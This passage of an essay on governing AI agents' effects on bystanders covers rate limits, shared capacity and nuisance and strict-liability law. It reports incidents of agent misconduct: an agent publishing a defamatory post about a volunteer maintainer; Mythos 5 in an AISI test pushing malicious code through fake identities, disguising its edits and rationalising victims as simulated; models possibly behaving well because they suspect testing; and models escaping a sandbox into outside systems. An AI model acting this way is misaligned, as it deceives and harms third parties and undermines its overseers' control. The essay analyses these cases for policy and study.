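Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a job quickly and 8 for finishing it slowly and putting a shared tool back. Each person who needs the tool can expect 10 if it is there and 2 if it is not, so each loses 8 if the agent uses the quick method. If the agent gives each person a weight of 0.1 and ignores the discount, the quick method carries a penalty of 0.8 per person affected. With two people the penalty is 1.6, which is less than the 2 the agent gains by being quick, so it leaves the tool where it is. With three people the penalty is 2.4, so the agent puts the tool back. One person who would lose 25 has the same effect,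 because 0.1 × 25 is 2.5.

Like the factory robot, the agent becomes more careful as more people are affected, without needing a fixed limit. It also protects a single user who has a lot to lose. This approach is similar to the balancing American judges do in nuisance cases, and it seems a better starting point than a headcount for anyone who can make the estimates.

Making them is the hard part, because somebody has to tell the agent who the others are and what they want, or the agent has to learn this by watching those people. This is manageable in a simulated room with three occupants. The owner of an npm package doesn't know who the others are or what they want, so the agent would need some of the information required for a headcount and a good deal more.

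Later research has found further gaps. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) points out that an agent can also do harm by changing what people know or believe. If it moves a file that everybody is still allowed to open, their prospects look unchanged, but people who don't know where the file went can't use it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested simulated assistants trained to increase one person's control over their surroundings. With a second person present, the assistants could greatly reduce that person's control and reward. Training them to help both people reduced the problem, though the user did somewhat worse. This small example of conflict between a principal and a third party suggests that an agent won't look after bystanders merely because it is good at helping its principal.

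### When the count is wrong

If what an agent may do depends on how many people it affects, people will try to change the count. The Tea protocol, a scheme that pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency, bases its rewards partly on how much other software depends on theirs. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 packages on npm that people had published to farm those rewards. Most did nothing useful, but a simple count of packages would have included them all.

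Under a density rule, someone who disliked a forum's agent could register 800 false accounts on a forum with 300 real members and push it over a limit of 1,000. The agent's principal might evade the limit by splitting one change that reaches 9,000 people into ten that reach 900 each. A platform could ignore accounts with no history and add together related changes made in the same month. Checking everyone's identity would be more reliable, but it would exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

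Honest estimates can be badly wrong as well. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. To keep it from attracting attention, he made it check whether each computer already had a copy. Owners could fake a "yes" to keep the program out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to the appeal court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he underestimated how often computers would be checked. The program made far more copies than he expected, and machines around the country crashed. People still say that it infected 6,000 computers. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when that figure first appeared, recalls that somebody guessed there were 60,000 computers on the network and that a tenth of them had been infected.

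An AI agent can make the same sort of mistake when it sends a message to an address called "all-partners" without knowing how many people will receive it. The email system has that number, so it makes sense for the platform to supply it rather than rely on the agent's guess. The agent may guess too low, because a low estimate would let it continue its task.

Counting people more accurately can also reduce their privacy. Someone who uses three services under different names will appear as three people unless the services compare records, and comparing them would link identities that the person may have wanted to keep separate. European data protection law tends to discourage this. Article 11 of the General Data Protection Regulation does not require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify people when it has no other need to know who they are.

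A platform could instead publish a deliberately inexact count. Differential privacy, a standard technique for this, adds random noise to the count so that nobody can tell from the result whether any particular person is included. With a fairly strict privacy setting, the published count would be wrong by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a program with 5,000 users. But if the program has three users, the published count would be zero or negative more than a third of the time, and an agent might conclude that nobody uses it.

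## When many agents are each harmless alone

Density, as defined here, counts only the people exposed to an action. Even an exact count does not show how many other agents are acting on the same people. If 50,000 agents each email the same person, each has a density of 1 and would get the most freedom, while a single agent that emails 50,000 people has a high density. A limit based on density would therefore not stop the 50,000 agents from flooding that person's inbox.

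### Two organs near one house

English judges dealt with a similar problem in Lambton v Mellish (1894). Two rival caterers ran merry-go-rounds near the claimant's home, each with an organ. Mellish, one of the caterers, argued that two rights cannot make a wrong, so if his own organ was not loud enough to be a nuisance, another man's organ could not make him liable.

Mr Justice Chitty disagreed. He held that if each man knew what the other was doing, and the combined noise was a nuisance, the neighbour could get an order requiring each to limit his own noise. An earlier judge had given the example of wheelbarrows left on a path. One may bother nobody, but a hundred are a serious obstruction, and no owner can escape liability by pointing out that his barrow did no harm alone.

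The American rule, in section 840E of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, is that other people's contributions to a nuisance do not excuse a defendant from liability for his own. If there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, each defendant pays only for his own part, but he has to prove what that part is. If the harm is indivisible, each is liable for all of it, so the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarises a case in which a court held mine operators jointly liable for groundwater contaminated by drainage from mines. The court noted that the Restatement allows this when it is unclear which of several polluters caused the harm.

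Neither way of assigning liability works very well when 400 agents together overload a website and it fails. If the failure costs £8,000 and the logs record the same number of requests from every agent, each principal would owe £20, which is too little to sue for. But a court might call the harm indivisible, because the site either stays up or goes down. One principal could then owe the full £8,000 despite being responsible for only a four-hundredth of the traffic.

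Chitty's condition that each man knew about the other is harder to apply to agents. The two caterers could hear each other's organs, but neither an agent fetching a page nor its principal can normally see who else is fetching pages. The company that operates the agents often can. If 300 of the 400 run on one company's servers, that company could add up their requests, so it seems fair to treat the company as knowing the total.

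In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) draws on a different section of the Restatement, 876, which covers people who act under a common design or substantially help someone else do wrong. Agents that happen to fetch the same pages at the same time have no common design, so section 840E, which does not require one, suits them better.

### Dividing a fixed capacity

Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests a second on top of what its human visitors need, and its rules let each agent send 5. A hundred agents send 500 between them, and the site copes. Four hundred send 2,000, and it slows down or fails, although every agent has obeyed the rules. The safe limit for each agent is the shared budget divided by the number of agents, N:

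limit per agent = 1,000 / N

| Agents | Requests per second if each sends 5 | Safe limit for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 |

With 400 agents, the principal of any one of them could truthfully say that stopping that agent would make no difference, because the other 399 would still send 1,995 requests a second.

An agent can't calculate this limit alone because it doesn't know N. The site could set a fixed limit low enough for its busiest day. If 10,000 agents might turn up, each could make one request every ten seconds. But on a day with only 100 agents, that limit would leave 99 percent of the site's 1,000 requests a second unused.

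Equal shares also waste capacity when agents need different amounts. If 390 of the 400 agents need one request a second and the other ten need 50 each, the total is 890, which the site can handle. An equal limit of 2.5 would still hold those ten agents to a twentieth of what they need. A better rule gives the light users everything they ask for and divides the rest among the heavy ones. This leaves 610 requests a second for the ten heavy users, who need 500.

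Agents could manage without knowing N if the site signaled when to slow down. Much of the internet already works like this. In 1986, congestion cut the speed of one link in California from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, a computer scientist, and his colleagues responded by changing how computers send data. A sender speeds up gradually while its data is getting through and slows sharply when some goes missing, so thousands of senders can share a line without counting one another.

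Websites can send similar signals. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, a guide for developers whose programs fetch data from Wikipedia and related sites, describes an error code for "too many requests" that usually comes with how long to wait before trying again. The signal only works if agents obey it. An agent that ignores it gets more than its share, and a principal who runs fifty copies of an agent gets fifty times as much as one who runs a single copy.

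### Automated traffic at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, has published unusually detailed figures on automated traffic. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that demand for the foundation's content has grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that the foundation's bandwidth use had risen by 50 percent by 2025, largely because of bots.

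Bots accounted for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres around the world. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. If the two percentages can be compared directly, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a human's.

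A budget that counted every request equally would therefore miss much of the load. Crossref, which keeps a database of scholarly publications, has addressed this by setting different limits for different types of request. Its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains that the change would mainly affect a few users who send many complex requests from several internet addresses.

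Many of these bots are simple crawlers, not AI agents, but agents have since added to the load. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia said in October 2026 that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage that May. The outage affected a service that researchers and developers use to query Wikimedia's database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the agents sent hundreds of thousands of queries to that service and millions of requests to Wikimedia overall. During the outage, half of the external queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

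Wikimedia says it believes the agents were OpenAI's, but it does not claim that they alone caused the outage. Some of them left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), Wikimedia found no evidence that agents used these notes to coordinate. Chitty's condition would be hard to meet if the agents had belonged to hundreds of strangers. But if one company operated them all, as Wikimedia believes, it could have counted their requests.

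The pressure is likely to grow on other sites too. Visits from bots harvesting content for AI rose by more than 60 percent in a year, according to data from the company 51Degrees reported in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026).

Wikimedia began introducing new limits in March 2026. Tweed (2026) explains in *Add support for new global API limits* that about a third of the requests through its programming interfaces (APIs) were unidentified. A program that Wikimedia can identify only by its internet address may now send 500 requests an hour, while one that logs in may send 10,000. Bots that a wiki's community has approved can send many more.

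These limits give developers a good reason to identify their programs, but they do not cap the total number of requests, because each user's limit stays the same when more users arrive. If 360 logged-in bots each sent 10,000 requests an hour, together they would send 1,000 a second. Ten times as many bots would send 10,000 a second without breaking the rules.

The limits also depend on telling users apart. Someone with 10,000 internet addresses could send 5 million requests an hour, or about 1,400 a second, without logging in. According to MediaWiki, crawlers increasingly route their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers. Some have succeeded. Heise's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia had mistaken bots designed to avoid detection for human visitors when counting visits.

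### Reports that take hours to check

People's time usually runs out sooner than a server's capacity. The free program curl, which transfers data, runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices, but in 2025 its security team had seven members. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about two reports were arriving each week. About a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated rubbish, and only about 5 percent of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four people usually worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours.

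If three people each spend an hour on every report, and 5 percent of the reports are right, finding one real flaw takes 60 hours of work. In earlier years, when more than 15 percent were right, it would have taken less than 20 hours.

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. Its reward programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so the project gave up something useful to protect its volunteers' time.

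Limiting each sender to one report would not have solved the problem, because a single wrong report can waste an afternoon and the next may come from another sender. A limit based on density would have helped even less. Each report went to at most seven people, so an agent could have sent one without asking anybody.

In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and it led the developers to fix about fifty bugs, so the use of AI alone does not explain the problem. But good reports also take time to handle, and if a thousand agents each found a real flaw in the same month, the team would still be overwhelmed.

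Other projects have restricted code contributions. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing proposed changes from outsiders. The following month GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, added settings that let a project turn off such proposals or accept them only from existing collaborators. Such limits protect code reviewers but also shut out newcomers who would have sent good work.

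Another option is to charge a deposit for each report and return it if the report is sound. The project would not need to know how many agents there were, or who ran them, because someone sending a hundred reports would have to pay a hundred deposits, however many accounts they used. Stenberg discussed the idea in 2025 but thought it rather hostile for an open project. It would also deter honest researchers who could not spare the money.

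### How radio transmitters share a limit

The United States has a system that divides a shared budget automatically. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service uses frequencies between 3,550 and 3,700 megahertz, where Navy radars and satellite earth stations were already operating. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules in 2015 that let other people run wireless networks there, as long as they protect these earlier users from interference. Companies that bought licences at auction come next in priority, followed by everyone else.

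Before a base station may transmit, its operator must register it with a coordinating database, giving details such as its location and antenna height. The database calculates how strong each transmitter's signal would be at an earth station. It limits the total strength of these signals, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one.

It does this much as the site that served its light users first did. As a simplified example, suppose an earth station can tolerate 100 units of interference, and four transmitters at full power would contribute 10, 20, 60 and 90, or 180 in all. An equal share of the 100 units would be 25. The two weakest transmitters contribute less than that, so they stay at full power and use 30 units between them. The database cuts the power of the other two until each contributes 35, which brings the total to 100.

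If someone then registers a fifth transmitter that would contribute 30 units, three transmitters have to divide the remaining 70, and each gets about 23. The newcomer reduces the shares of two existing transmitters, but the earth station is as well protected as before. This approach uses priority more precisely than the courts have. The earth station gets a fixed level of protection for being there first, and nobody gains a larger share by registering a transmitter early.

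Navy ships move, so coastal sensors monitor for their radar. When a sensor detects a ship, the database has five minutes to make enough transmitters stop or change frequency. Several companies run these databases, and they exchange records every night so that each can include the others' customers in its calculations.

The system depends on predictions of how far signals will travel. If the predictions are too cautious, transmitters have to reduce their power for no benefit, so the regulators relaxed some of their assumptions in 2024. Even so, hundreds of thousands of base stations now share the band, which is good evidence that software can divide a limit among many users who don't know one another.

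### What agents would need

To share a limit in the same way, AI agents would need a common register of the agents using a resource, a way to link each request to an agent and its principal, and a coordinator that both sides trusted. Someone would also have to know how much total use the resource can bear. The owner of a website can test how many requests its servers can handle, but it is much harder to say how many reports seven volunteers can read before one of them gives up.

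Enforcement would be harder than it is for radio. The FCC's technical rules allow a base station to use the band only if it follows the database. But anyone can write an agent that ignores a coordinator, so the site would have to turn away excess requests itself, relying on whatever right it has to refuse agents.

The operator of a single website is the obvious coordinator, because every request passes through the site's servers. An outside register would be more useful when agents spread their activity over many places that depend on the same people. For instance, agents might send reports to forty small projects that the same five volunteers maintain. Each project would receive only a few reports, so its records wouldn't show that the volunteers were overloaded.

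Some of the necessary parts exist or are under development. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has been working on a way for bots to sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so that sites can check who operates them. In 2024 Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, released Vouch, a simpler tool that lets trusted members of an open-source project vouch for new contributors. Other projects can choose to rely on the list of people vouched for.

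A coordinator could use these to recognise fifty copies of one principal's agent and give the copies a single share of a budget between them, although none of these divides the budget itself.

The objection Wikimedia heard most directly was to the effort of getting a bot approved for a higher limit. A volunteer wrote on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for its developers, that a contributor might drop a task if it took a month or more of discussion just to retrieve some data or make 1,000 edits. Wikimedia replied that the limit for logged-in users should be high enough for most bots that would not otherwise need approval, and offered to discuss exemptions for busier ones. After the first limits took effect, another volunteer told the list that they still felt more restricted with each change. Volunteers' bots do a lot of Wikipedia's maintenance, so a system that drove volunteers away while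 large companies hired staff to handle the paperwork would have failed at its main purpose.

A common register could also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. In one week, someone's agent might visit the websites of a cancer charity, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer. A site doesn't need that person's name to check that the agent is within its share. Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, lets a visitor present a token that a site can check without identifying whom it was issued to. A coordinator could give each principal a fixed number of tokens a day, to divide among as many copies of an agent as they liked. But if an agent did serious damage, the site could not easily trace its principal.

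The register could also give too much power to whoever runs it. A large technology company could approve its own agents in minutes and make a competitor's wait for months. Even a charity may have mixed motives. Wikimedia sells high-volume access to commercial users, so it has some financial reason to keep its free limits low, although it can give community and research projects high-volume access for free.

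The radio system reduces this risk by having several companies run databases under the same rules, so an operator unhappy with one can move to another. Agents could use a similar arrangement, but it would be harder to set up. The FCC has authority over every base station in the band, but no regulator has authority over all the agents that visit a popular website, because they come from all over the world.

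## Harms that a headcount misses

An agent can keep within its share of a website's capacity and still seriously harm one of its users. A limit based on density would do little to prevent this, because only one person is exposed. The individual risk caps in the rocket launch rules would not help much either, because they limit the chance of an accident. In two incidents in 2026, agents acted against particular people.

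### An attack on a volunteer

Matplotlib is a free, volunteer-run library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make it run faster. According to Willison (2026), the account was responding to a request that the project had labelled as a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. The volunteers were already coping with a flood of machine-written code.

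The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping. The post also claimed that nothing had been wrong with the code.

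The technology news site Ars Technica withdrew its early article and admitted that it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Shambaugh later reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's operator had come forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in fixing bugs in scientific software, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They said that when the agent told them about comments, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

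Nobody has been able to verify this story. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without being told to, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh also found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a one-line instruction from the operator. The agent later posted an apology.

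A density rule would have limited the agent's code change more strictly than its post, when the post needed the stricter limit. The code change was minor and needed a maintainer's approval, but it would have had a very high density because it would eventually have reached everyone who installed a new version of matplotlib. The post would have had a low density because it was about one person, and the agent could publish it without anyone's approval. Counting the post's readers would not have helped, because they were not the people it harmed.

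Shambaugh was better prepared than most people. He recognised that the author was an agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers' records, and had time to write a detailed reply the same day. Someone looking for work, with no blog and no idea what OpenClaw was, could have suffered much more from the same post.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that July in which models had to find protected data on a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of the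 19 actions AISI identified.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the exercise. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

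During the exercise, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this explained the attack. They replayed the situation in a simulation from just before the model submitted the code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, so they edited the summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But with only about four, it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person.

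The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. This is probably the most useful result for anyone writing permissions, because a plain prohibition prevented most of the attacks after information about the victim had failed to reduce them. The result comes from replays of a single incident, though, and the researchers tested the prohibition only in combination with the 16 edits. A failure rate of 12 percent is also far too high for a prohibition to be the only safeguard.

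Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Its broader assessment of Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This fits the replays, in which the model went ahead despite knowing about the harm.

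Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the two newer models mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried this in 32 percent of samples, but it usually also said that the results it saw were fabricated, so its behaviour is hard to interpret.

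The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for bad behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models had really improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

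### Wrongs that do not depend on numbers

The law deals with this kind of conduct through assault, fraud and defamation rather than nuisance. Someone who punches a stranger cannot defend himself by saying he hurt only one person. The character of the neighbourhood, which can matter in nuisance, does not excuse fraud. In defamation, the number of readers affects the damages, but telling a damaging lie to one person, such as the victim's employer, can be enough for liability. English law has required serious harm to the victim's reputation since 2013, so a judge must still weigh the harm, but harm to one person's reputation can be sufficient.

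AI agents need similar fixed prohibitions, which apply at any density. These can't simply copy the legal definitions, because fraud depends on what the liar knew or intended, and, as Balkin points out about algorithms, there is little use in searching a program for malice. Prohibiting particular conduct is more practical. For example, an agent should not invent people to put pressure on someone, or submit code while concealing what the code does.

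Public accusations are harder to regulate, because a tenants' group might reasonably use an agent to publish evidence against a bad landlord. Banning agents from criticizing named people would protect Shambaugh, but it would also protect the landlord. A better rule would require a person to read and adopt the accusation before the agent publishes it. The accused would then have someone to hold responsible, provided whoever adopted the accusation gave their real name.

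The prohibitions should also cover attempts. To win a civil claim for fraud, a victim must have relied on the lie and lost something, so a maintainer who saw through the fake accounts would have no such claim. Under English criminal law, however, a person who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money or property can be guilty of fraud even if nobody believes it. A permission should work like the criminal rule, because it is meant to stop the agent before anyone suffers a loss.

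A rule's wording also matters. According to the instructions its operator published, MJ Rathbun already had a rule against being unpleasant or leaking private information. The instructions allowed everything else, and they told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. A rule against publishing anything about a named person without the operator's approval would have been much easier to apply.

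### Whether severity is enough

Someone could accept all these examples and still reject a separate list of prohibitions, on the grounds that the mistake is to count people without asking how badly each would suffer. The "considerate" agent described earlier avoided that mistake, since one person with a lot to lose could be enough to change its behaviour. A rule that weighed severity could also cover harms that nobody had thought to list.

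This is a good answer for accidents. A change to one patient's medication would count as severe enough to need approval, whatever the density.

The nuisance model works less well when an agent can benefit many people by wronging one. Suppose a faster version of a program would be worth a penny to each of a million users, or £10,000 in total, and that bullying the maintainer into accepting it would cause £3,000 worth of distress and lost work. Bullying would then have a net benefit of £7,000. With two million users the net benefit would be £17,000, so the maintainers of the most popular programs would have the least protection. Someone could prevent this by giving the maintainer's distress so much weight that no benefit to users could exceed it, but that would in effect prohibit the bullying.

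The calculation also depends on who estimates the harm. An agent that decides the maintainer is simulated will count no harm and no people affected. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had just been confused, some of their mistakes should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

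The most convincing version of the objection is that a platform could set the severity of each type of action in advance, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement. This would probably work for most actions. But a high severity score normally means that the agent must ask its principal, and a principal has no right to approve the deception of a stranger. A company can hire someone to test whether its own staff fall for fake messages, because the company has agreed to the test. The maintainer in AISI's case had not agreed to be deceived.

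### Sudden, hidden and permanent harm

Prohibiting deliberate wrongs would still leave harmful accidents, and nuisance law is poorly suited to many of them. It developed mainly for interference that continues, that the neighbours notice and that largely ends when the defendant stops. The New Jersey family who complained about golfers could see them go past every weekend, and moving the tees solved the problem. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, and an order not to do it again would do little for the people whose records were in it.

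Other harms can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest.

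Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records and was willing to look. Nuisance law relies on a neighbour who knows that something is wrong, but an organisation may never learn that an agent has entered its system unless somebody tells it.

Some harm is sudden and permanent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital agent that wrongly lowers the priority of a critically ill heart patient, who then dies. Only one person is harmed, so the density is 1, and there is no continuing interference for a court to stop.

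### Reservoirs and dangerous activities

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) retells the nineteenth-century case of Rylands v Fletcher. Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his cotton mill in Lancashire. He did not know that old mineshafts under the site, which had not been properly filled in, connected with Fletcher's mine. Water broke through and flooded the mine. The House of Lords held Rylands liable, on the principle that someone who collects a thing on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there at his peril.

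The rule in Rylands is a form of strict liability, under which the defendant's level of care does not matter, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. English judges have since narrowed the rule. The defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, though not the way it came about, and courts now treat the rule as a kind of private nuisance that covers isolated escapes from land. In Transco v Stockport (2003), the House of Lords confined it to extraordinary and unusual uses of land. A pipe carrying water to a block of flats did not qualify, even though a leak from it had washed away an embankment.

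American courts have developed a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it is unsuitable for the place
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

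Under the fifth factor, storing explosives in a city centre is more likely to attract strict liability than storing them in a desert. Crowding therefore counts against the defendant, whereas in nuisance law it often means the neighbours must put up with more. The fifth factor supports the proposal for AI agents better than the locality rule does, although a court only has to consider the place alongside the other factors and does not need to count the people there.

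A federal appeals court showed the limits of this factor in Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid (1990). A toxic, flammable chemical had leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. The yard's operator argued that the manufacturer should be strictly liable for sending the chemical through a densely populated area. Judge Richard Posner rejected the claim. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. He added that railway lines meet in big cities, and that a longer route around them might not have been any safer.

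The choice between negligence and strict liability also depends on why newer models did better in AISI's scenarios. If better training cut the attack rate from 60 percent to 0.3 percent or less, developers can greatly reduce the risk by taking care, and negligence law may be enough. If the models held back mainly because they suspected a test, developers may not yet know how to control the risk, and the argument for strict liability is stronger.

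The other factors depend on how someone uses the agent. AISI's exercise fits the list fairly well, because few organisations run models with strong hacking skills, no filters and an open internet connection. An agent that books meeting rooms hardly fits it. As agents become more common, the fourth factor will also count against strict liability, as it does for cars.

### Current arguments about strict liability for AI

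The reservoir comparison became topical in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They exploited a software flaw that OpenAI did not know about. UK Human Rights Blog compares this flaw with the shafts under Rylands' reservoir and suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if the flaw was not reasonably evident. One argument for strict liability is that a victim can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model. But the blog doubts that English judges will extend strict liability, because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, trespass to goods may fill some of the gaps, and each escape makes the next one easier to foresee. The blog is probably right, but the first victim of each new kind of failure would then have the weakest claim.

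Abungu would keep negligence and make foreseeability easier to prove. American courts would treat physical injury by an autonomous agent as foreseeable, and the victim would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events. The justification is that developers choose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to explain or predict, often because those systems perform better. This would help the heart patient's family but not Shambaugh, because the argument is limited to personal injury.

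The law on animals is another model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a statute based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does. Its concern is that if an agent had no history of bad behaviour, its user would escape liability because they could not have known it was dangerous. Under the 1971 Act, however, the keeper's knowledge matters only for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. A person who keeps a tiger is liable even if it has always been gentle. If Parliament classed agents with strong hacking skills as dangerous, their users would likewise be liable even if the agents had clean records.

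Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents with dogs and their wild relatives in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. He sorts them by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. He classes what is evidently the matplotlib agent as a fox, meaning that it is fairly low in danger and has no owner. The agent did have an operator, but the operator stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh was in much the same position as if there had been none. Strict liability would not have helped him unless he could find out whom to sue. Weinstock suggests that a banking website, for example, could refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner.

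A principal who is easy to find and able to pay still cannot restore a record that had no backup. Before an irreversible action, an agent should have to make a backup or, if that is impossible, wait for a person to check the action, even if it puts only one outsider at risk.

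## Who can object and what they can obtain

An outsider who knows which company runs an agent still needs somebody with the power to make that company change its behaviour. In Santa Monica, California, the city supported residents who objected to a fleet of driverless taxis, but they waited more than a year for an order that lasted less than three weeks.

### Robotaxis on Broadway

In November 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo began charging and cleaning its cars at two lots near homes on Broadway in Santa Monica. Residents soon complained of humming, reversing beeps, flashing lights, workers talking at night and traffic in a nearby alley (Hall 2026, *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*).

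According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, the city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people in 2025. Neighbours described up to 85 beeps in a row and as many as 58 cars at one lot. One night in November, attendants took about 20 minutes to clear a queue that filled the alley.

None of this involved bad driving. One car reversing at 3 a.m. would probably not be a nuisance, but dozens were using the alley every hour. The problem resembles that of the two fairground organs in Lambton v Mellish, but here one company controlled all the cars and could change them together. Waymo updated their software, which by its own account made the beeping more than 90 percent quieter. It also put up barriers against light and sound and banned vacuuming between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m.

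On November 18, 2025, the Santa Monica city council voted 6-0 to demand that the Waymo charging lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December the city sent ten narrower demands, including letting in one car at a time and restricting Waymo's overnight traffic within half a mile. Waymo sued on December 17, asking a court to declare its operations lawful, and the city countersued for public nuisance a week later. Ferris (2026), in *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, calls this the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging.

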